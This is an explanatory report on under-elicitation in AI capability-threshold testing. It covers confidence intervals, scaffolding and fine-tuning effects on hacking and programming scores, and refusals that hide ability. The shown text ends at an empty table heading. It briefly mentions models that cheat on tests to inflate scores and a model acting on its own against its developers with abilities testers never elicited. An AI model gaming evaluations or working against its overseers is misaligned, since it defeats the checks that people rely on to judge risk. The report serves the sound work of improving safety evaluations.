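# Under-elicitation as a one-sided error in tests of AI capability thresholds

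## What is a capability threshold test, and what is under-elicitation?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer, a regulator or a policy requires extra safeguards or restrictions on a model. To find out whether a new model has reached one, developers and governments give it tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, such as breaking into a computer network or troubleshooting the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, and count how often it succeeds. If the score is low enough, they conclude that the model has not reached the threshold, which is called a below-threshold verdict. Under-elicitation occurs when testers get less out of the model than the people whose use of it matters could get, because the testers use poor prompts, too few tools or too little computing power. The score is then too low, and a model that has reached the threshold can receive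 a below-threshold verdict.

Many of the thresholds in use come from AI developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, these voluntary policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

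### Verdicts and what they cost

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical policy. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. If a model's scores stay below levels OpenAI set in advance, an internal committee may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action.

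In August 2026, for example, early tests of a model named Astra left OpenAI unable to rule out the Critical level, so it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had built a chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

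A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a below-threshold verdict on a model that is at or above the threshold, and a false alarm is an above-threshold verdict on a model that is below it.

The Astra case gives an idea of the burdens a false alarm would impose, though OpenAI has good evidence that its verdict was right. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release. It planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Some of the burden falls on people who defend computer systems, because the abilities that help attackers find flaws also help defenders fix them.

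A false pass does no immediate harm, but the harm could be enormous if somebody later misuses the model. OpenAI sets its thresholds only for harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that would either happen at once or have no feasible remedy. A company that has raised a false alarm can keep testing and lift the restrictions. After a false pass, it has much less reason to test again, and the first sign of the mistake may be the harm itself. A test that errs mostly towards false passes therefore errs in the more dangerous direction.

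### What the evaluator chooses

A trained model does nothing until someone sends it text and decides what to do with the reply. Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show what it can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, calls it part science and part craft in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. An evaluator has to settle at least the following:

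- the prompt, meaning the written instructions, which can encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts;
- the tools, such as a command line, a programming environment or access to the internet;
- the scaffolding, which is the program around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it act in repeated steps;
- any fine-tuning, which is a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to stop the model from refusing the test questions;
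- the number of attempts at each task, and how to pick the best one;
- the token budget, which is the most text, counted in word fragments known as tokens, that the model may process on one attempt.

An everyday programming task shows how much these choices can affect the result. A shop wants a program that reads a year of sales from a spreadsheet and prints the total for each month. Most rows write the date in the format "2026-03-04", but a few dozen from an older till use "4 March 2026", and one row is blank. In a bare setup, the tester gives the model the request and the first few lines of the file, allows a single reply and runs the code. The model's program is sensible but crashes at the blank row, so the tester records a failure.

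Without retraining the model, the tester now gives it a command line, the whole file and an added instruction to run the program and check the totals before handing it in. The first version crashes as before, but this time the model sees the error message, adds a line to skip blank rows and runs the program again. The total for March looks too small, so the model searches the file, finds the odd dates and submits a program that works.

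That example is invented, but evaluators meet failures of this kind in practice. METR (2024), in guidelines for testing AI agents, described agents that write a large block of code in one go without testing it, agents that submit an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, and a bug that cuts short the task instructions. METR advised evaluators to fix such failures where a simple fix exists, or to count the run as a success, and to let a failure stand only where no fix is obvious, as when the model reasons wrongly about a hard technical idea. METR presented these rules as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tested by experiment. The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate, because METR counts unsophisticated scaffolding among the possible causes of failures with no obvious fix, so a failure that seems to show the model's limit may be due to the tester's setup.

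For this reason, a success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that in December 2026 two OpenAI models completed an AISI test that simulates the computer network of a company producing sensitive commercial research. Those models can therefore do at least that much. Had they failed, they might still have succeeded with a better setup. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything the model can do.

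Developers accept much of this. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful ability.

### Whose results count

Barnett and Thiergart also concede that, where the worry is misuse by people, evaluators need to find only what those people could get a model to do, rather than everything it could ever do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this much narrower aim "human-bounding elicitation", which means putting an upper limit on the dangerous performance that a human adversary could reach by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model.

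To state such a limit, an evaluator has to specify a reference actor, which is the person or group whose skill, time and money are stated and whose results serve as the standard. The elicitation gap is the performance this actor could get from the model minus the performance obtained in the test.

In an invented example, a developer sets a threshold at 30% success on a set of hacking tasks, runs the model 200 times and sees 40 successes, a rate of 20%. A student with a free weekend could get the model to succeed on 22% of such runs, and a criminal group with two engineers and a month could reach 35%. The elicitation gap is 2 percentage points for the student and 15 for the criminal group. The below-threshold verdict is correct if the threshold is about students, but it is a false pass if the threshold is about criminal groups.

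In this example, the model's "true capability" is not a single number until someone specifies the actor. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues similarly that a statement about what a model can do, without an account of the elicitation behind it, describes only one testing setup.

Some thresholds name an actor. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who might make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns a well-resourced team that might make novel weapons, such as a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The actor matters because, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues, one model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert,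 a well-equipped organisation and a state. These actors start with different resources and also differ in how well they can elicit a model's capabilities. AISI points to differences in technical skill with elicitation methods, the subject knowledge to write good prompts and judge the answers, and computing power.

Anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can fine-tune the model, but a customer who uses it through a website often cannot. OpenAI therefore commits to matching its elicitation to the access it expects attackers to have, and to testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

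After naming the actor, a developer still has to show that its testers did as well as that actor would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on this. It gave one company half marks because the company listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but did not tie them to any account of what attackers would do. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs. They are much less sure about states, which have money and specialists, and whose real abilities are classified.

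The definition fits misuse best. For a threshold on automated AI research, the natural reference actor is the developer's own staff, who may be very good at elicitation. The definition fits least well when the concern is a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had managed to elicit.

### Random error and bias

Even with the actor settled, a test score can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error varies from run to run and averages out over many runs. Bias, or systematic error, stays the same when the testers repeat the test in the same way. METR's guidelines contain an example of each. An agent may guess sometimes too high and sometimes too low when estimating how many tokens a plan will use, and these errors partly cancel over many runs. Or it may consistently underestimate a task's difficulty,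 which lowers the score in every batch. Under-elicitation is a bias. For example, if the scaffolding lacks a useful tool, it lacks that tool in all 200 runs.

Statisticians have a standard way to report the random part. For a success rate *p* observed in *n* independent runs, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed rate and the rate that endless repeats of the same test would settle on, is approximately

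√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.20 × 0.80/200) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. A cautious tester who wants to know how high the long-run rate might plausibly be adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate:

0.20 + 1.645 × 0.028 ≈ 0.247.

This is the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. If testers always calculated it this way, the limit would lie above the long-run rate about 95 times in 100. Here it is about 24.7%, well below the 30% threshold. Bad luck is also an implausible explanation for the low score, because if the long-run rate were 30%, 40 or fewer successes would occur in only about one in a thousand tests.

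The model therefore appears to pass. But the long-run rate in this calculation applies to the testers' own prompts, tools and token budget, and more runs would only estimate that rate more precisely. The formula does not include the 35% that the criminal group could reach.

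## Why do confidence intervals miss this error?

Statisticians calculate a confidence interval from the variation between runs, and under-elicitation, being a bias, adds nothing to that variation. A simple model keeps the two errors apart:

measured score = attainable score − elicitation gap + random error.

The attainable score is the success rate the reference actor could get from the model. Random error can be positive or negative, but under fairly ordinary assumptions the elicitation gap is never negative.

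### Why the gap has one sign

Suppose a criminal group could set up a model in ten ways, each with its own long-run success rate on a set of hacking tasks. The group tries all ten and uses the best. Testers with less time use only one. The gap between the group's long-run success rate and the testers' is zero if the testers happen to choose the best setup and positive otherwise, so it is never negative.

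The likely size of the gap depends on how much the setups differ. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for a related case, where a developer tries several configurations of a test and publishes only the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of ten averages about 1.54σ above the mean. Messing is worried about inflated published scores, but the same arithmetic applies when an attacker picks the best of ten setups that really differ. If σ is 5 percentage points, testers who chose a setup at random would score about 7.7 points below the criminal group on average.

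This argument assumes that the group can do whatever the testers can, which is often false for weaker actors. A developer's staff can fine-tune a model in ways that a student with an ordinary account cannot, so the gap may be negative for that student. The argument also assumes that the group recognises a better setup when it finds one, and that the score counts only real successes. A model that cheats or has already seen the answers can score higher than its abilities warrant.

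### What more runs do to the error

Statisticians often express the size of an error by squaring it and averaging over many imagined repeats of the whole test. Because random error averages zero, the squared error splits neatly into two parts:

mean squared error = gap² + *v*/*n*,

where *v* is the variance of a single run and *n* is the number of independent runs. The first part is the square of the bias, and it does not depend on *n*. The second part is random error, which halves when the number of runs doubles. For runs that either succeed or fail, with a long-run success rate *p*, the variance *v* is *p*(1 − *p*).

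In the earlier example, the threshold was 30% and the criminal group could reach 35%. Suppose now that the testers' setup has a long-run rate of 25%, which leaves a gap of 10 points and is close enough to the threshold for luck to matter. With 200 runs, the mean squared error is

0.10² + (0.25 × 0.75)/200 ≈ 0.0109.

The square root of this, which is the typical size of the error, is about 10.5 percentage points. With 1,000 runs it is 10.1 points, and no number of runs will bring it below 10. With 19 or more runs, the gap makes up more than half of the mean squared error.

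So the extra runs hardly make the score more accurate, and they make a wrong pass more likely. Suppose a model passes if the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is below 30%. With 200 runs, 49 successes give an upper limit of 29.5%, which is a pass, and 50 give just over 30%, which is not. A setup with a long-run rate of 25% produces 50 successes on average, so the model passes about half the time. With 1,000 runs the interval is narrower, and the model passes with up to 276 successes. It averages 250, so it nearly always passes.

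| Independent runs | Most successes that still pass | Chance of a false pass, 10-point gap | Chance of a false pass, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 47% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 133 | 81% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 276 | 97% | under 0.0001% |

The rule works very well when there is no gap, and extra runs make its rare mistakes less frequent. But if the gap is 10 points, extra runs only confirm that the testers' own setup is below the threshold.

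An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore do better to spend more of it on elicitation, even if the score becomes noisier. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to try out prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. Otherwise they may mistake a lucky fit to the test questions for ability. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

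Suppose the 200 runs covered 200 separate tasks, and the testers now use 150 of them for tuning and 50 for the final score. The standard error roughly doubles. But if the tuning halves the gap to 5 points, the typical error falls from 10.5 to 8.2 points, and the chance of a false pass falls from 47% to about 8%. The better elicitation accounts for the drop in false passes, because with the same 5-point gap and all 200 runs the chance would be only about 5%. The smaller test also makes a model that really is well below the threshold more likely to miss a pass through bad luck.

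### Repeating a test until the interval clears the threshold

It seems natural to ask for more runs when a result is close, and METR's 2024 example protocol for testing how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own does this. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, but the 95% interval still includes the threshold, the developer should keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval falls below it, or else treat the model as above it. The developer also has to correct for early stopping, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first good result gives several chances to get one by luck.

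With that correction, the rule controls random error. A model whose long-run score in the testers' setup is at or above the threshold will rarely pass, however often they check the results. This is useful because METR had seen large differences between repeated runs of the same agent with the same instructions.

The rule doesn't correct for the gap, though. In the example above, the testers' setup has a long-run rate of 25%, so a developer who keeps repeating the test will eventually get an interval below 30%. The chance of a false pass is about 50% at 200 runs, and with enough further runs a false pass becomes almost certain.

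In its protocol, METR also tells developers to keep improving the prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning until another team could not quickly and predictably do better, and to adjust the score for further elicitation before comparing it with a threshold. A developer who used the repetition rule without these steps would have no protection against under-elicitation.

### What published error bars cover

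*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A score then varies both because another sample might have been harder and because the model might answer the same question differently on another try. Asking the same questions again reduces only the second kind of variation. In one of the paper's examples, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial for the model. Repeating them endlessly removes two-thirds of the variance, and only adding new questions can reduce the rest.

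Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The runs in the table above have to be independent for the same reason. Five attempts at each of 200 tasks would usually provide less information than one attempt at each of 1,000.

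Miller also warns against a shortcut that can replace random error with bias. Testers can make a model's answers vary less by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one-third and certainty across a set of true-or-false questions. Its average score is 67%. At zero temperature, it always gives the answer it finds more likely, which is correct for three-quarters of the questions, so it scores 75%. The change removes the variation between runs but shifts the score by 8 points.

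*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, also distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained. Confidence intervals for the broader measure are wider because they account for the choice of questions. Neither measure accounts for the better answers a more skilled user could get from the same model.

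Messing comes closer to addressing this error by calculating intervals that account for some of the testers' choices, such as the wording of the prompt and which AI model marks the answers. The effects of these choices do not average out as the number of questions grows, so intervals that ignore them become less reliable in larger tests. In one exercise, AI models rated political ideology on a numerical scale. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 49% of the time, compared with 93% for Messing's wider intervals.

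Even the wider intervals would not account for under-elicitation. Messing treats prompts as random draws from a population and estimates their average score, whereas an attacker wants the best prompt. In the example with ten setups, a perfect estimate of the average would still be 7.7 points too low. Messing also compared rewordings of the same instruction, so the variation between them could not show the effect of an untried tool or fine-tuning method. Messing similarly notes that if AI models that mark answers share a bias, averaging their marks reduces the variance but "leaves bias intact".

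The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends repeated trials and standard errors for random variation, and separate experiments with prompts and settings for elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, because readers can't judge the quality of the elicitation from the score and its standard error alone.

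### When models improve faster than the tests

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, study what happens when AI systems keep getting more dangerous and the tests do not keep up. They measure danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and rank tests by the level of danger each can reveal. In their model, a test can miss an ability but never detects one that is absent. The estimate of a system's danger is the highest level any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

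The size of the shortfall depends on the sensitivity of the tests. Suppose they detect danger at a constant rate *k* per level, and the system's real level is *Y*. The chance that they detect nothing above some lower level *y* is then

e^(−*k*(*Y* − *y*)).

Once *Y* is well above zero, the estimate is on average about 1/*k* levels too low. Tests that are four times as sensitive cut this bias to a quarter.

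In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, the threshold is level 5 and AI systems become more dangerous by one level per time step. The less sensitive tests miss the crossing altogether a little under 10% of the time, and when they detect it, they are 1.5 steps late on average. Tests four times as sensitive are half a step late.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for levels above 6, so sensitivity there falls to 0.1 per level. The less sensitive tests now miss the crossing about 40% of the time, and the more sensitive ones about 10%. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, both kinds of test miss it more than 80% of the time, and good tests at lower levels help little.

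Repeating the old tests does not help either, because under the model's assumptions each test would give the same result again. Evaluators learn something new only from better tests, or from existing tests that used to be beyond the system's abilities. An underestimate can also lead to further underestimates, because evaluators decide which tests to build next partly from their last estimate of danger, and if it was too low, they may aim the new tests too low.

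Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they say the model's strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests can raise false alarms, and a test's sensitivity is hard to work out from its published results. The model deals with missing or insensitive tests rather than weak elicitation itself, although weak elicitation would similarly reduce sensitivity.

### Overconfident error bars in physics

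Physicists have estimated measurement errors for far longer than anyone has tested AI models, yet they have often made their error bars too small. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published in 1986) looked at how measurements of quantities such as the speed of light changed over time. They counted how often a new result was more than 2.3 reported standard deviations away from an old one, a method Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) explain in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*. This would have happened about 2% of the time if the old error bars had been right and the errors had followed a bell curve, but it happened roughly 10% to 40% of the time.

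One of Henrion and Fischhoff's examples closely resembles under-elicitation. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil move through air. Fifteen years later, his result was found to be off by 0.6%, or three of his standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. That value affected the calculation for every drop, so measuring more drops would not have exposed the mistake. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, notes that laboratories often based their stated errors on a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions. Those conditions hold many biases constant, so the stated error doesn't include them.

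The problem did not go away with modern equipment. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields. If errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in about six comparisons out of ten million. They differed that much in 2% of the medical comparisons, and in 12% of the comparisons between laboratories that had measured the same thing. Some of the causes were very hard to guess. For the first five years of experiments at the Large Electron–Positron collider, nobody realised that stray current from nearby electric trains was affecting measurements of a particle's mass.

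Errors in physics can go in either direction, whereas under-elicitation always lowers an AI test's score. Physicists also often try to include systematic errors in their error bars, and many of those error bars were still too small. The standard error of an AI test usually includes only random error, so there is even less reason to trust it as a measure of total error.

Agreement between testers is not much reassurance either. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements, made before 1973, of a slight asymmetry in how certain particles decay. The six agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody could find a reason in the experimental procedures. Several AI evaluators who all used the same scaffolding could likewise agree on a score that was much too low.

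## How much do prompts, tools and fine-tuning change the result?

The most direct way to measure the effect of elicitation is to run the same tasks on the same model with a different setup. Researchers have done this many times since 2023. The differences in score range from almost nothing to more than 90 percentage points, depending heavily on how poor the first setup was.

### Post-training and scaffolding

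A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Its developer then trains it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and use tools. In March 2024 METR published an experiment that compared the effects of post-training and scaffolding. The experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without post-training and two later versions that OpenAI had released in 2023.

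METR gave the models 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering hard science questions. It also wrote four scaffolds. The simplest let the model run commands and Python programs, the second used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing and editing files. In the fourth and most elaborate, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on about 9,000 human ratings, picked the best.

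With the simplest scaffold, the version of GPT-4 without post-training succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30%. METR's better scaffolds raised the June 2023 version's success rate to 38%, but the 8-point rise was not statistically significant, and the 30% and 38% figures each had a margin of error of about 6 points. OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing the older GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

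Both figures could be too high, because METR chose tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents and kept some kinds of task only if a GPT-4 agent had solved at least one of that kind. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training, so some of the 25-point rise may be due to that version's poor prompts.

The figures may also be too low. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, which offered limited kinds of training, and it left out obvious techniques such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Few of its tasks were dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to improve its models at dangerous tasks, which would leave outsiders more room to improve them.

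METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But it is easy to make one less capable. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

### Converting an improvement into training compute

An extra 8 points on one test may be a bigger achievement than an extra 8 points on another. To compare improvements across tests, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert them into training compute, which is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

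1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a tool or a better prompt, and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Often the data give only a lower bound on the gain. In one case, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model chose the best. Together they beat a larger model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train but answered without such help. The gain was therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

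In other cases, Davidson and colleagues had to estimate how performance rises with compute. In one set of maths results, 200 times as much compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. A better way of training the model that checks solutions raised it by 8 points. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. AISI describes the benefit of elicitation as "between five and twenty times" the training compute, but some enhancements in the survey fell outside that range. Fine-tuning for these enhancements typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so many people who could never train such a model could still improve one.

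Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in the individual estimates. They ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that test. Their calculation gave one combination of fine-tuning and voting among answers a gain of 1.2 million, which they consider implausible. They also could not calculate a gain for many scaffolds, because a bare model cannot browse the web or run programs, however much compute went into training it.

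Some techniques once counted as enhancements are now part of the model. In 2023 users had to ask a model to think step by step, whereas developers now train models to do this before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this training, together with the longer thinking it allows, improved results on several maths and science tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The estimate is very uncertain, and about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement.

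An evaluator can't use a compute-equivalent gain to predict how far a hacking score would rise without also knowing how that score depends on training compute.

### Higher scores on old cyber tests

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests published in 2024, provides one of the largest measured gaps. It reported that no model did very well at exploiting software flaws, and concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. But the tests showed each model an entire program and asked for a single answer, without letting it write out any reasoning.

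Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated two groups of tests with a system called Naptime. Naptime let the model reason at length, read the code piece by piece, run Python and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked each attempt automatically, so the model could make several and keep a successful one. The table gives average scores out of 1.00 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

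| Test | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, easy shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The tools made an enormous difference on the buffer overflow tests, even with one attempt. On the memory corruption tests, they helped little until the model also had many attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that an unintended flaw made some of these programs very easy to crash. Without that flaw, Naptime's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, so part of the apparent improvement came from a fault in the test.

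Smaller models benefited less from the tools. With one attempt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.04 on the buffer overflow tests. Adding one sentence to the prompt that told the model to find and exploit a flaw raised the 20-attempt score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to 0.72.

Later that year Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported 95% on a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 40%, but with older models and slightly different sets of puzzles. The paper's own results with a single model, GPT-4o, give a fairer comparison. In a basic setup with ten attempts at each puzzle, GPT-4o solved 43 of 85. With better tools, more turns and instructions to plan and reason, it solved 79 with only five attempts at each.

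No single change explains the rise. Turtayev and colleagues' best agent solved 81 puzzles. When they removed the extra software, the planning step and the additional turns one at a time, it solved only three or four fewer each time. They suspect the models had seen some of the puzzles in training, which could have raised the scores in both setups.

The published scores for these models were clearly much too low, but that does not mean the models were dangerous. Even after seeing their results, Glazunov and Brand thought AI needed substantial progress before it could meaningfully help security researchers in their daily work.

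### Scaffolding and newer models

On ordinary programming tests, the choice among well-made scaffolds now seems to matter much less than it used to. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reports that GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% on a set of real software repairs, depending on the scaffold. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. Different teams reported these scores, and the second range mixes two models, so the comparison is only a rough sign that the gap has narrowed.

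Liu and Han (2026) provide the best evidence in *What Does a Harness Buy?* because they also reran each model with nothing changed. They tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. On their larger set of 445 programming tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. On 45 harder tasks, changing the scaffold altered the result of about 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold.

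Two other results are consistent with this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks and found that the scaffold mainly changed the cost, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared scaffolds by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, did not clearly beat METR's general scaffolds, though METR cautioned that its versions of the two products were still rough.

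Larger differences still appear, though some are partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by 27 points, which was four of the test's 15 tasks. When the researchers reran another model with nothing changed, its score moved by two tasks.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require browsing and reading files and, contrary to Starace's expectation, did not find that stronger models depend less on their scaffolding. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst when runs with a software fault were excluded, and 14 points higher when those runs were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points. The simplest scaffold had a different browsing tool from the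 other two, so its structure alone may not explain the 28-point difference. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made the planning steps in the other scaffolds more useful than usual.

Standard scaffolds can also perform worse than products that customers already use. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a hard programming test with the test's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. An evaluator who used the standard scaffold would have underestimated the score available to paying customers by 9.5 points.

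A single technical problem can matter more than the general quality of a scaffold. One model in Liu and Han's experiment scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode did not continue answers that reached a length limit. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the harder tasks. Liu and Han also cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one.

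Fine-tuning can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han describe a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. Evaluators who move such a model into their own scaffold, perhaps to treat all models alike, may lower its score considerably.

In the earlier example, the model scored 20% against a threshold of 30%. A better scaffold that added 5 points would leave it below the threshold, while one that added 14 would put it above. So the narrower differences on programming tests are reassuring only if they carry over to dangerous tasks, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on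 CORE-Bench Hard. In cybersecurity, AISI found that better scaffolding consistently improved results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Developers also work especially hard on improving models' programming ability, and the scaffolds in these comparisons are mature products. A new test of laboratory troubleshooting may have only the scaffold its designers wrote.

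### Refusals

A model may also fail a task by refusing to attempt it. Developers train models to refuse many requests for help with hacking or weapons. If testers count refusals as failures, the model's score reflects its refusals as well as its ability.

Suppose that in the example with 40 successes in 200 runs, the model refused 67 times. Its success rate on the 133 runs it attempted would be 30%, which is the threshold. This estimate might still be wrong, because the refused tasks could be harder or easier than the rest. To measure the rate across all the tasks, the evaluator needs a version of the model that attempts every one.

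Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, show how much a model's willingness to answer can differ from its ability. They first asked models chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but too harmless to trigger refusals, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% correctly. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A tester who had used only the dangerous requests might have concluded that o1 knew much less chemistry than GPT-4o.

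Refusals protect the public as long as they work, but they may fail, or someone may steal the model's weights and retrain it. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to test each model before adding safeguards, to find out what it could do without them, and again afterwards, to find out whether the safeguards work. A low score in the second test is evidence about the safeguards but provides little evidence about whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

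In mid-2025, few companies published results from tests both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google had reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

### What published papers leave out

Since the setup can matter this much, readers need to know what it was. *Frontier Lag* checked how often academic papers report it. The audit covers 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested named language models on tasks in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. The auditors could obtain the full text of about a quarter of them.

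| Information | Share of relevant full texts that state it |
|---|---|
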